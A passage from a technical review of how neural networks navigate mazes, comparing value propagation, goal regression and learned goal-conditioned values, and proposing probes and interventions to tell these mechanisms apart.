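The inner part is a weighted average of the neighbour's value and the square's own reward. If *p* is near 1, the neighbour's value passes through almost unchanged. If *p* is 0, the square keeps its own reward and no value passes through it. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, *p* = 0.9 on open squares and *p* = 0 on walls, the goal's value stays at 1 and a square *d* moves away gets exactly 0.9^*d*. These values form the discounted distance field.

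*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) uses a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. This produces the same field shifted down by 1, so the goal's neighbours get −0.1 and the squares beyond them get −0.19.

The outer maximum keeps the larger of the old and new values, so values never fall, just as the sets *S*ₖ in exhaustive regression never shrink. A value that is too high stays until the network starts again from the reward map, whereas an ordinary backup could lower it.

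To choose a move, the agent goes to the square with the highest value in the 3×3 block around it. This uses no action numbers, and the map doesn't specify how to move. Christen and colleagues used this property by having a planner of this type choose nearby target positions while a separate controller handled the movement. They could then transfer the planner from a simple ball to a humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom, which would not be possible with a stored sequence of motor commands.

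Nardelli and colleagues trained all their networks by trial and error and tested them on maps up to 64×64. Their intermediate design, VProp, also has a propagation factor but allows negative rewards, so it can represent a wall with either a low propagation factor or a negative reward.

| Test maps | Value iteration network | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
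| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

These are average success rates over five training runs. The difference between VProp and MVProp is the most informative, because the main change in MVProp is that it can't use negative rewards as walls. This difference fits Nardelli and colleagues' explanation that networks trained on small maps learn penalties for walls that are too small to make long detours worthwhile. The value iteration network's results are harder to interpret because it did worse here on 16×16 maps than in Tamar and colleagues' own trial-and-error experiment, so some of its failures may come from training difficulties.

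### Removing value iteration from the network

Lee and colleagues removed the parts that make a value iteration network resemble value iteration. They noted that it is a recurrent network that stores one number per square and uses an unusual nonlinearity, the maximum over actions. Their gated path planning network replaces this update with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit that learns how much of its stored state to keep and how much new input to add. In the comparison, the LSTM stored 150 numbers per square.

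The spread is still local. At each update, a convolution combines the hidden states around a square into a single number, which the LSTM on that square uses to update its own state. But nothing makes that number a value, because the update contains no reward, discount or maximum over actions. In the tested version, the later updates don't receive the map again, so any information they use about the walls has to be in the hidden state.

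The gated network did better in almost every comparison. With each network at its best settings, the gated network found shortest routes from 99.2% of squares in 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions, compared with 93.9% for the value iteration network. On 28×28 mazes, the figures were 98.3% and 93.0%. The gated network also learned faster and varied less between training runs.

Lee and colleagues found that the gated network's lead over the value iteration network grew when there was less training data, from 99.9% against 97.3% with 100,000 training mazes to 97.8% against 90.3% with 10,000. This is surprising because a network with a built-in method has less to learn, so the method should help most when data are scarce. They suggest that the built-in structure may not help generalization, or that it may help but also make the network so hard to train that the benefit disappears. The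 results don't show which is right, although the unstable training gives the second explanation some support.

Local spread still mattered. With 3×3 kernels, the gated network reached only 66.2% with 5 updates and needed 20 to reach 97.4%. The value iteration network shows a similar pattern. Both networks need enough updates for information to cross the board, whatever that information is.

A network whose architecture can perform value iteration may not have learned to do so, and a network with no part built for value iteration can solve the same mazes. Tamar and colleagues trained their networks to predict moves, and many value maps give the same moves. For example, adding a constant to every value or doubling them all leaves the ranking of neighbouring squares unchanged. Values far from the training routes can be wrong with little effect on the training loss. The network has ten action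 channels for eight moves, and only the final layer connects channels to moves, so the claim that a channel represents "the value of moving north" is a hypothesis about that network.

We know even less about what the gated network stores. Its 150 numbers on each square could encode a distance, a direction, both, or something else. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so one would have to examine the hidden states and change them.

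### Designed fields and fronts

Some systems are designed so that their activity depends on distance from a goal. Because we know how these systems work, they show how many different mechanisms can produce similar patterns of activity.

*Endotaxis* (Zhang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) models animal navigation by treating nearness to a goal as a "virtual odour". A network of map cells learns which places are next to each other. Activity starts at the cell for the agent's current place and weakens as it spreads through the learned connections. A goal cell responds more strongly the closer the agent is to the goal, and the agent moves in whichever direction strengthens that response.

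The activity spreads from the agent, not from the goal, but a plot of the goal cell's response for every position of the agent would still look like a distance field. A map whose values fall with distance from the goal is therefore poor evidence about where the computation started. Finding the starting point requires watching the activity over time while the agent stays still.

Two preprints from November 2026 describe systems in which activity does start at the goal. So far the only results for either system come from its own authors.

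Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, study small networks that solve puzzles by settling into a low-energy state. Their basic model solves mazes with a single route by dead-end filling, which means repeatedly erasing dead ends until only the route between start and goal remains. This fails in mazes with loops, because neither side of a loop is a dead end, and the basic model solved none of the looped test mazes. They therefore added a hidden layer with one number *z* per open square and the update

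*z*(*s*) ← [ sum of *z* over the open neighbours of *s*, plus 1 if *s* is the goal ] / *m*

where *m* is a learned number greater than 4. If all numbers start at 0, a square *d* moves from the goal first becomes active after *d* + 1 updates. The layer always settles to the same final map, because a square has at most four neighbours and each update therefore shrinks the largest error to at most 4/*m* of its previous size.

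This looks very much like value iteration, but it sums over neighbours where a Bellman backup takes a maximum. Each number in the finished map therefore adds up contributions from all routes to the goal, including longer ones, so it depends on the number of routes as well as their lengths. For example, if *m* were 4.1, the numbers would fall to about a quarter with each step along a long corridor, but only to about three quarters with each step across a wide open hall, far from the goal. Two squares at the same distance could then have very different numbers. When *m* is large, the shortest routes dominate. Hoover and colleagues are right to call the field "distance-like".

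A second stage extracts the route. Each square points mainly to the neighbour with the largest *z*, adjusted by a learned preference between directions, and these pointers form a tree rooted at the goal. The network starts with every open square switched on and switches off the tree's leaves until only the branch from the start remains. In effect, this is dead-end filling again, this time on a tree, which has no loops.

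With 29 learned parameters, this model solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. In the one failure, a dead end of six squares next to the route stayed on. Hoover and colleagues had built in the starting point of the spread as a fixed input at the goal. When they replaced it with learned inputs for each type of square, the model solved 0 of 300 mazes, and training did not find another starting point in this test.

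The other preprint is mainly a theory of the brain. He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, propose that neurons and synapses carry variables that build up while a circuit violates some constraint, and then push its activity back. One of these variables limits how long a cell can stay active. In a maze, this produces a travelling front:

1. The network activates the goal.
2. A silent cell becomes active if a neighbour is active and its own trace of recent activity is low.
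3. The cell then falls silent and cannot fire again for a while, so the front moves outward and doesn't turn back.
4. The traces fade with time. Cells near the goal fired first, so their traces are the weakest, and a path from the start toward ever weaker traces leads to the goal.

He and Wu state as a theorem that the front reaches each place at a time equal to its distance from the goal. The activity is only on or off, and the distance is recorded in its timing and in the traces it leaves. This is essentially the wavefront method that LaValle describes, carried out by cells.

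He and Wu report shortest paths in all 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells and in all 300 larger mazes, which measure up to 240×240. Without a signal from the goal, the system found no path. These scores are weaker evidence of learning than they sound, because He and Wu used the training mazes only to choose the order of directions for breaking ties and to decide that the front should start at the goal. The rest of the system is a designed breadth-first search, which should find shortest paths in a maze of any size.

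He and Wu also describe a version with two waves, one spreading backward from the goal and the other forward from the current position. Multiplying the waves gives high values only to places that are both reachable from the current position and useful for reaching the goal. Activity can therefore spread from both ends and mark a route between them without the system forming a subgoal.

### What is missing for goal regression

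Like backward planning, all the goal-anchored systems above begin at the goal and use each location they reach to find the locations one step before it. MVProp's barriers work somewhat like preconditions, since no value passes through a square with *p* = 0. Hoover and colleagues' tree of pointers is the closest thing to a plan. It links every square to the next step toward the goal, and the second stage keeps a single route.

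A penalty for entering walls is much less like a precondition. If an action requires a clear square, goal regression never uses that action when the square is blocked, but a value iteration network that penalizes entering walls will use it whenever the alternative route is long enough.

A value iteration network also doesn't use its value maps to select a subgoal. It updates the whole board *K* times even if the goal is right beside the agent. Its values lack the links between steps that Pollock's plans include.

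The biggest gap is in goals with several conditions, because one number per square cannot represent the conditions jointly. As with the key and the locked door, the usual remedy is to add maps. Lee and colleagues did this for an agent that has to turn before it can move in a new direction. Its goal is a square and an orientation, so the network receives four goal maps, one for each orientation. This works for four orientations, but Sokoban has far too many box arrangements to give each its own map.

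## Does a goal-conditioned value function spread anything when the agent acts?

A value iteration network recomputes its values every time it runs. An agent can also do this work in advance by learning a goal-conditioned value function during training. This function takes a state and a goal and estimates how good the state is for reaching that goal. Value spreads backward from goals while the agent learns the function, but when the agent acts, it can get the few values it needs directly from the function, without spreading value across the maze.

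### Learning the distance to every goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an early method of this kind, called DG learning, for agents whose goal keeps changing. An example is a delivery robot that gets a new destination after each trip. The agent stores a number *DG*(*s*, *a*, *g*) for every state *s*, action *a* and goal *g*. This number estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from *s* to *g* if it starts with *a* and then acts optimally. Whenever the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in *s′*, it applies the update

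*DG*(*s*, *a*, *g*) ← (1 − α) *DG*(*s*, *a*, *g*) + α [ 1 + min over *a′* of *DG*(*s′*, *a′*, *g*) ]

If *s* is already the goal, the number is 0. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The bracketed part is the backup for a distance field. Value iteration requires a model of where every action leads, whereas DG learning uses only the step the agent has just taken.

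When the agent steps from *s* to *s′*, it learns something about every goal, not just the current one, so it can update its estimates for all goals at once, as Kaelbling explains in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*. When goals changed, this method needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. It also needs a lot of memory, because it stores a value for every combination of square, move and goal. A maze with 100 squares and four moves has 40,000 of these. But choosing a move takes little computation, because the agent only compares the four values for its current square and goal.

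*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a neural network that can estimate values for combinations it wasn't trained on. The update has the same form but uses discounted rewards instead of step counts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and can collect it only once, unlike in a value iteration network's internal model.

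If moves are deterministic, the best possible value is again γ^*d* for a square *d* moves from the goal. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Other work gives a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, and *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the resulting value as the negative of the distance in steps. With a discount this is only approximately true, because the value is −(1 − γ^*d*) / (1 − γ). For a square six moves away, that is −4.69 when γ is 0.9 and −5.85 when γ is 0.99. The ranking of the squares is the same in either case.

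A learned value can differ from the true distance for other reasons. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) defines the value for a given policy, so distances are longer under a policy that wanders than under one that takes the shortest route. *ChronoForest* (2026) uses learned distances to estimate how long routes are, including in mazes, but explicitly does not claim that these distances equal the true number of steps.

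### The spread during training

An agent walks several times down a corridor of five squares, from square 1 to the goal on square 5. It updates one value after each step, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. All values start at 0 except the goal's, which is 1.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
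| After walk 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After walk 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first walk, the agent learns something useful only at the last step, because until then every next square still has a value of 0. Each later walk carries value back one more square. The pattern is the same as in value iteration, except that each row is a whole trip through the corridor. After training, an agent on square 1 reads 0.66 immediately.

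The order in which values spread depends on the agent's experience. If the agent stores its first walk and replays the steps from last to first, it learns all four values from that one walk. In a neural network the spread is even less orderly, because all states and goals share the same weights. An update for one square also changes the estimates for others, including some the agent has never visited.

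Training doesn't even have to work outward from the goal one step at a time. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, build long distances by joining shorter ones:

*V*(*s*, *g*) ← max over *w* of *V*(*s*, *w*) × *V*(*w*, *g*)

Here *w* is a state between *s* and *g*. In the corridor, the values of going from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 are both 0.81. Their product is 0.66, the correct value for going from 1 to 5. If the agent starts with values only for single steps, each round can double the distance those values cover, so a goal 100 moves away needs 7 rounds instead of about 100. To make this work with neural networks, Park and colleagues consider only states *w* that the agent visited between *s* and *g* on a recorded trip, and they replace the strict maximum with a softer one.

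Park and colleagues call *w* a subgoal, but the rule is not goal regression, because it involves no preconditions. The rule also runs only in training, and the trained agent chooses its actions without looking for a *w*.

The joining rule can give wrong distances when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, a teleporter sends the agent with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or a place ten steps away. The rule works as if the agent could choose where it lands, so it gives a distance of 2, although the correct value corresponds to a distance of about 6.4. More data would not fix this. They address it by bringing back the one-step update, which averages over the places where the agent might land.

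### A map without a wave

To plot a goal-conditioned value function on a grid, you fix the goal, evaluate the function for every square, and colour each square by the result. Schaul and colleagues drew such maps for a maze with four rooms. A good map of this kind looks like the output of a finished run of value iteration.

However, the map comes from evaluating each square separately, and the order of evaluation doesn't change it. In the design that Schaul and colleagues mainly used, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers and another does the same for the goal. A simple formula, such as a dot product, then combines the two lists into a value. The goal has no effect on the state's list and enters the calculation only when the lists are combined, so its influence cannot travel from square to square.

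The short lists need not look like distances either. Schaul and colleagues reconstructed approximate value maps of the four-room maze from only three numbers per square and three per goal. One of the three appeared to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two together appeared to encode which room a square was in. These numbers do not form a distance field, even though the function's output does.

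In another experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on the true values for goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24% on a scale where random moves score 0% and optimal behaviour scores 100%. The network learned by fitting the values it was given rather than by backing them up from one state to the next. So a value map that falls with distance from a goal doesn't prove that value spread through the network, even during training.

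### Three sources of goal-anchored activity

If a researcher finds activity in a network that is strongest at the goal, it could have come about in at least three ways.

| | What the network holds for squares away from the goal | What happens when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Field computed at run time | A value on each square that the updates have reached | Values spread outward from the goal over repeated updates |
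| Field recalled from training | A value for any square, once someone asks for it | The network computes each value directly from the state and the goal |
| Marked goal | Nothing that depends on distance from the goal | Later parts of the network use the goal's location in some way |

Networks built to iterate, such as value iteration networks, can compute a field of values at run time, while Schaul and colleagues' network retrieves one learned in training. A marked goal only records where the goal is, like the goal channel in a value iteration network's input.

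Some agents combine recall with computation. In a larger version of DG learning, Kaelbling divided the maze into regions, each around a landmark. The agent learns distances within its region and to neighbouring landmarks, then looks up which landmark to aim for next on the way to the goal. In her experiments, the agent recomputed the distances between landmarks only once every 1,000 steps. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reviews some recent methods that describe each goal by its distances from all other states. With these methods, the policy receives something like a finished distance field as input.

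Recall is simplest when the maze never changes, because the weights can then store its distances. For a maze the network has never seen, the weights can at best hold a general method for estimating distances from a picture of the walls. A deep convolutional network might do this by passing information along the corridors from one layer to the next, much as Tamar and colleagues' network could when each of its updates had separate weights. So a network that runs only once per move may still spread information through the maze within that single pass.

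### The mouse and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an existing network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The network sees an image of the whole maze, passes it once through 15 convolutional layers and some fully connected ones, and chooses a move. It has no memory between moves. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner instead.

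The network also has a value output, used in training to judge how well the mouse is doing. Since the image shows both the mouse and the cheese, this output is a kind of goal-conditioned value function. But it gives a single number for the mouse's current position, and the moves come from a separate output. To map the values, you would have to run the network once for each square. Mini and colleagues' experiments concern the moves.

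About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each with 16×16 activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations were positive where the cheese was and shifted when the cheese moved. To test what these channels do, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should matter when the other maze has its cheese somewhere else, but not when only its walls are different.

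Mini and colleagues measured this at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This is evidence against a distance field in these channels. Such a field depends on the walls, so one from another maze should often send the mouse the wrong way. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a field from another maze can still point the right way by chance.

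A second measure gave weaker results. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. So replacing the cheese channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that have an unusually strong influence on moves in general.

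The network's architecture gives a stronger reason to doubt that these channels hold a complete field. Convolutions are local, so by this layer cheese in a corner of the image can affect at most 25 of the 256 positions in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect about 100. Most positions therefore cannot yet contain any information about how far away the cheese is.

### Moving the goal with one activation

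Mini and colleagues also tried to redirect the mouse. In one of the 11 channels, they set a single activation to +5.5, far above its usual level, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was much harder to steer to some places than to others, especially places far from the route to the top right corner.

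To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the mouse's typical probability, at each step, of moving correctly toward the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At these rates, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without deviating only about 1% or 3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these channels don't carry.

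If a network propagates value from the marked location, moving the mark would redirect the agent. It would also redirect an agent whose network plans by goal regression, because regression starts from the same location, or one whose network has learned a rough rule such as "go right if the cheese is to the right and the way is open". All of these methods use the input that the edit changes, so the edit's success cannot show which of them the network uses.

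Another experiment supports the interpretation that the activations mark the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations in the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the activations as the mouse moved, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were not there. This also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the difference did not draw the mouse to the cheese more strongly. This makes sense if the activations record where the cheese is, because recording the location more strongly adds no new information.

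The mouse's choices are weak evidence against a pure distance field. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese, even after they accounted for the number of steps. A correct discounted value depends only on the number of steps. However, the two distances are closely correlated, and leaving either one out lowered prediction accuracy from 82.4% by less than one percentage point.

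### Channels that point in a direction

A later analysis of the same network found that many channels in the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected layers, correspond to directions. One channel is highly active when the network is about to move the mouse up, and another when it is about to move it right. The analysis found the "up" channel by comparing two mazes that differed in a single wall, which changed the correct first move toward the cheese from right to up. Since that wall strongly affected the channel, the network must have combined the walls with other information by this layer.

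When the cheese was in the training area, these channels almost always pointed toward it. When it was elsewhere, they often pointed toward the top right corner. With the mouse on a decision square and the "right" channel highly active, the mouse went right in 98% of the mazes, but going right led to the cheese in only 33% and to the corner in the rest.

The channels also affect what the mouse does. In 1,000 test mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse reached it 40% of the time. Setting the "up" channel to zero raised this to 52%, since moving up was usually a mistake in these mazes.

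These channels have high values only around the mouse, so they describe its next move rather than giving action values for the whole board. They can also point to a corner with no cheese in it, which would not happen if a wave spread only from the cheese. It could happen if there were two fields, one around the cheese and one around the corner, and the stronger one decided the move. It could also happen if the network had learned a tendency to go toward the top right that the cheese sometimes overrides.

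Seven convolutional layers and the fully connected layers lie between the cheese channels and the move. Showing that value propagates there would require finding numbers on the squares between the cheese and the mouse that depend on path distance and on the numbers on neighboring squares. Showing goal regression would require finding, for example, intermediate squares that serve as subgoals and are linked to the moves that lead on from them. The experiments on this network found neither. They also don't rule out other methods. For instance, the mazes have no loops, so dead-end filling would find the route to the cheese without giving any square a value or forming subgoals.

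## Which observations and interventions would tell the two readings apart?

Researchers usually begin by colouring each square of a maze according to a network's activation there and watching the colours change from tick to tick. This shows where activity starts and how fast it travels, but a distance field and a stored plan can produce nearly the same picture. Probes narrow the possibilities less than one might expect. Most tests that can separate the two readings involve changing something and observing the effect.

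### What pictures leave open

Here is the 4 by 4 grid from earlier, with the goal in the top right corner and the discounted values for γ = 0.9. The drawing on the right has an X wherever the value is above 0.7.

```
0.73  0.81  0.90  1.00        X  X  X  X
0.66   #     #    0.90        .  #  #  X
0.59  0.53   #    0.81        .  .  #  X
0.53  0.59  0.66  0.73        .  .  .  X
```

The values fall smoothly in both directions around the wall. The drawing looks like two chains of steps leading to the goal only because the choice of threshold separates these seven squares from the rest. If the values start at zero, the chains also grow backward from the goal by one square per update, as two partial plans would.

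Averaging can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a network in a corridor of five squares, with the goal on square 5, puts a 1 on every square of the agent's route and a 0 everywhere else. If the agent starts equally often on squares 1 to 4, the average activation is 1 on square 4, 0.75 on square 3, 0.5 on square 2 and 0.25 on square 1. The average falls with distance from the goal, as a value would, even though each run contains only ones and zeros. Looking at the raw activations from single runs is therefore safer.

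A pattern can also spread in the right order without contributing to the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) studies language models that answer questions about which nodes of a graph are reachable from a starting node. One of these models, Coconut, feeds its hidden state back in as its next input several times before it answers. Earlier researchers had found that these steps seem to cover nodes farther and farther from the start, as in breadth-first search, which visits every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on.

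Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in the same way but replaced the feedback with fixed learned inputs, and it showed the same pattern. When they removed the intermediate steps from both models at test time, accuracy on the graph problems barely changed, going from 98.0% to 97.8% for Coconut and from 95.4% to 95.6% for the control. On arithmetic problems, the same removal cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Such a model can therefore depend on its intermediate steps, but it did not depend on them for the graphs, where the spreading-search interpretation had looked most convincing.

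A maze network with small kernels has less freedom than a language model, since it has to carry information across the board somehow. But the same two checks still apply. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a control network that lacks the supposed mechanism, and they can interfere with the pattern to see whether the agent's route changes.

### What the size of a probe shows

Bush and colleagues took their probe labels from the agent's later behaviour, so they could label a square "up" or "never" only after the episode had ended and they knew where the boxes had gone. A probe trained on these labels predicts what the agent will do, and it can use anything in the network that determines the agent's moves, including plain values.

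A network might store only a distance field, with an agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the smallest distance to the goal. A linear probe that receives the 3×3 block around a square can score each direction as minus the distance stored for the neighbour in that direction, which gives the agent's move the highest score. If these moves are drawn as arrows, they form unbroken paths to the goal, because each one leads to a square one step closer. The paths look just like a stored plan, although the probe compared the neighbours to produce them.

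A probe that receives only one square cannot make this comparison. In the grid above, the second square of the top row and the third square of the right-hand column both have the value 0.81. The agent should go right from the square in the top row and up from the one in the right-hand column. If the probe receives only the value 0.81, its output has to be the same for both squares.

The same small probe succeeds with an action-value field, because it only has to pick the direction with the largest number. In this field, the square in the top row holds 0.81 for "right" and 0.66 for "left", and the square in the right-hand column holds 0.81 for "up" and 0.66 for "down".

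| What each square holds | Can a one-square probe find the direction? | Can a 3×3 probe? |
|---|---|---|
| One value | No | Yes |
| One value per action | Yes | Yes |
| The planned move | Yes | Yes |
| Only the walls, goal and agent nearby | No | Sometimes, for example beside the goal |

The last row is why a baseline is needed. Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board and compared F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a probe's "up" labels that are right with the share of true "up" squares it finds. For box pushes, the one-square probe trained on the raw board scored 0 on three of the four directions and 0.31 on the other. The one-square probe trained on the network's middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on all four.

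Giving the probe a 3×3 block raised the middle layer's scores only to between 0.93 and 0.94, but it helped more in the outer two layers, by up to 0.12 for a single direction. Some information about direction may be spread over neighbouring squares in those layers. But neighbours would help even if every square held its own planned move, since a square is more likely to continue a path if the square before it points there. Either way, the one-square probe's high scores mean that the network stores more than one value per square.

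This does not yet favour a plan over values, because a convolution can easily copy a value map into four other channels, each shifted by one square. Every square then holds the values of its four neighbours, which amounts to an action-value field. We can distinguish such a field from a stored move by looking at the moves the agent doesn't make. An action-value field ranks all four directions, so a probe should also be able to recover the second-best move and how much worse it is. A plan that records only the chosen move lacks this information.

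### Why "never" needs the start

Bush and colleagues' fifth label, "never", is harder to explain with a field that spreads only from the goal, because it depends on where the agent starts. If the agent in the 4 by 4 grid starts just below the top left corner, its shortest route runs along the top row, and the square marked 0.81 in that row gets the label "right". If the agent starts in the bottom row, on the square marked 0.66, its shortest route runs up the right-hand column, and the 0.81 square in the top row gets the label "never".

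Both cases have the same walls and goal, so they have the same distance field. A probe that reads only this field gives that square the same label in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A network that supports correct "never" labels therefore has to carry information about the start, which for box routes is the box's position, to squares all over the board.

However, values can carry this information too. A network could compute a second distance field that spreads from the start and add it to the first. With the agent at the left, the square in the top row is two moves from the goal and two from the agent, for a total of 4, the length of the shortest route. The square marked 0.81 in the right-hand column is two moves from the goal and six from the agent, for a total of 8. A square can be on a shortest route only if its total equals that route's length. He and Wu's two-wave version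 works in much the same way, but it multiplies instead of adding.

A probe can also score high on "never" by predicting it almost everywhere, because most squares never have a box pushed off them. Bush and colleagues' one-square baseline reached an F1 of 0.963 this way, compared with 0.994 for the probe on the middle layer. A stricter test would keep the walls and the goal fixed, move the start, and score the probe only on the squares whose correct label changes.

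### Information that nothing depends on

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves 30×30 mazes by repeatedly updating two hidden states and then marking a path. By the final step, their linear probes predicted facts about the solution, such as whether the path was valid, with about 90% accuracy. But when they removed the probes' directions from the network's activations, its performance changed about as much as when they removed random directions.

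The network may still use the information, since it could store the same fact along several directions, and removing one would leave the others. But the experiment shows that a probe can be accurate without locating anything the computation depends on.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their Sokoban network. They tried to change the agent's action by editing either the channels they had identified or the directions a probe had learned. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and editing the probe directions in 82.5%. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute this larger gap to probes that gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the agent's path.

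### What each reading predicts

The table below compares a distance field, exhaustive regression and selective regression, which expands only promising subgoals and keeps a route of linked actions. All three are idealised, and each move has length 1 unless otherwise noted in the row. They run until they finish, and the first two don't stop when they reach the start.

| Intervention | Distance field | Exhaustive regression | Selective regression | What it can separate |
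|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the start | Same map | Same sets | New route on different squares | Selective regression from the other two |
| Read squares far from the route | Correct distances | Correct round numbers | Nothing, or remains of abandoned branches | Selective regression from the other two |
| Block a corridor on the route | Distances rise behind the block | Squares behind it join later | New route | **Very little**: all three change |
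| Block a corridor off the route | Distances rise behind the block | Squares behind it join later | Same route | Selective regression from the other two |
| Add a second goal | Each square gets the distance to the nearer goal | Each square joins in the round set by the nearer goal | Route may change, most squares stay empty | Selective regression from the other two |
| Change the goal's reward | Discounted values change in proportion, step counts stay the same | No change | No change | Reward values from regression |
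| Make some squares costlier to enter | Numbers change, and perhaps the route | No change | No change, unless costs guide the search | Fields that track cost from plain regression |
| Lower one square's activation once | Square recovers, and a dip moves away from the goal | Square rejoins in the next round | Step stays missing until something repairs it | All three, if updates continue |
| Raise one square's activation once | Error spreads, then fades | Error stays and spreads | False step stays until something checks it | Fields from regression, with exceptions |
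| Require two conditions at once | A map of single squares fails if the conditions interact | Works on joint states | Works if each subgoal keeps both | Maps of single squares from computations over joint states |
| Cut the number of updates | Far squares get no value | Far squares don't join | Route stops short of the start | **Nothing** |

Most rows separate selective regression from the other two computations. Only reward, cost and edits to a single square separate a distance field from exhaustive regression, because the two otherwise match in every round. A researcher who varies only the layout of a plain maze can therefore learn whether the network covers the whole board, but not which of those two computations it uses.

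**Moving the start and reading far squares.** An empty region far from the goal doesn't rule out value iteration, which may not have reached it yet, so it helps to give the network more ticks before the agent moves. Bush and colleagues did this for another purpose by making their agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During the pause, a distance field should keep filling the board, but a selective planner that has found its route should add nothing in the far region.

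**Blocking a corridor.** This test is more informative if it opens corridors as well as closing them. An ordinary backup handles both changes. MVProp, whose values never fall during a run, would respond to a new opening but keep outdated high values behind a new wall until it restarts. A stored plan is likely to make the opposite error. A wall across the route makes the plan fail, but a new shortcut leaves it valid, so a planner that stops searching once it has a route may miss the shortcut. In a handful of hand-made levels, Bush and colleagues' network replaced its route whenever they added a wall but sometimes kept the old route when they removed one. That asymmetry fits a stored plan better than either type of value update.

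**Changing the reward.** Doubling the reward doesn't affect the agent's behaviour when there is only one goal, so two goals with different rewards make a better test. With γ = 0.9, an agent that propagates value should choose a goal worth 2 over a goal worth 1 if the first is at most six moves farther away, because 2 × 0.9⁶ is 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is 0.96. An agent that uses goal regression without rewards would always choose the nearer goal. Most trained agents receive no reward as an input, so a researcher would have to train one with goals of visibly different worth.

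A network that passes the test requiring two conditions could still be using values over richer states, as in the corridor with the locked door. A failure is more informative, since it suggests that the network treats each square or each box separately.

Cutting the number of updates doesn't tell the two readings apart. If an agent does better with more ticks, this shows only that its network needs repeated updates, as both value iteration networks and gated networks do. Moving the mark at the goal is just as uninformative, because all three start from it.

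### One square in a corridor

The rows on single squares need more care because the outcome depends on the update rule. For example, suppose a corridor has the goal at one end and six more squares, numbered by their distance from the goal. The goal's value stays at 1. Each update simultaneously sets every other square's value to 0.9 times the highest value among its neighbours.

After the map has settled, someone sets square 3 to 0 once and then leaves it alone. The numbers in bold are wrong.

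| | Goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| After the edit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | **0** | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | **0.53** | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Update 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | **0.48** | 0.53 |
| Update 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | **0.43** |
| Update 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

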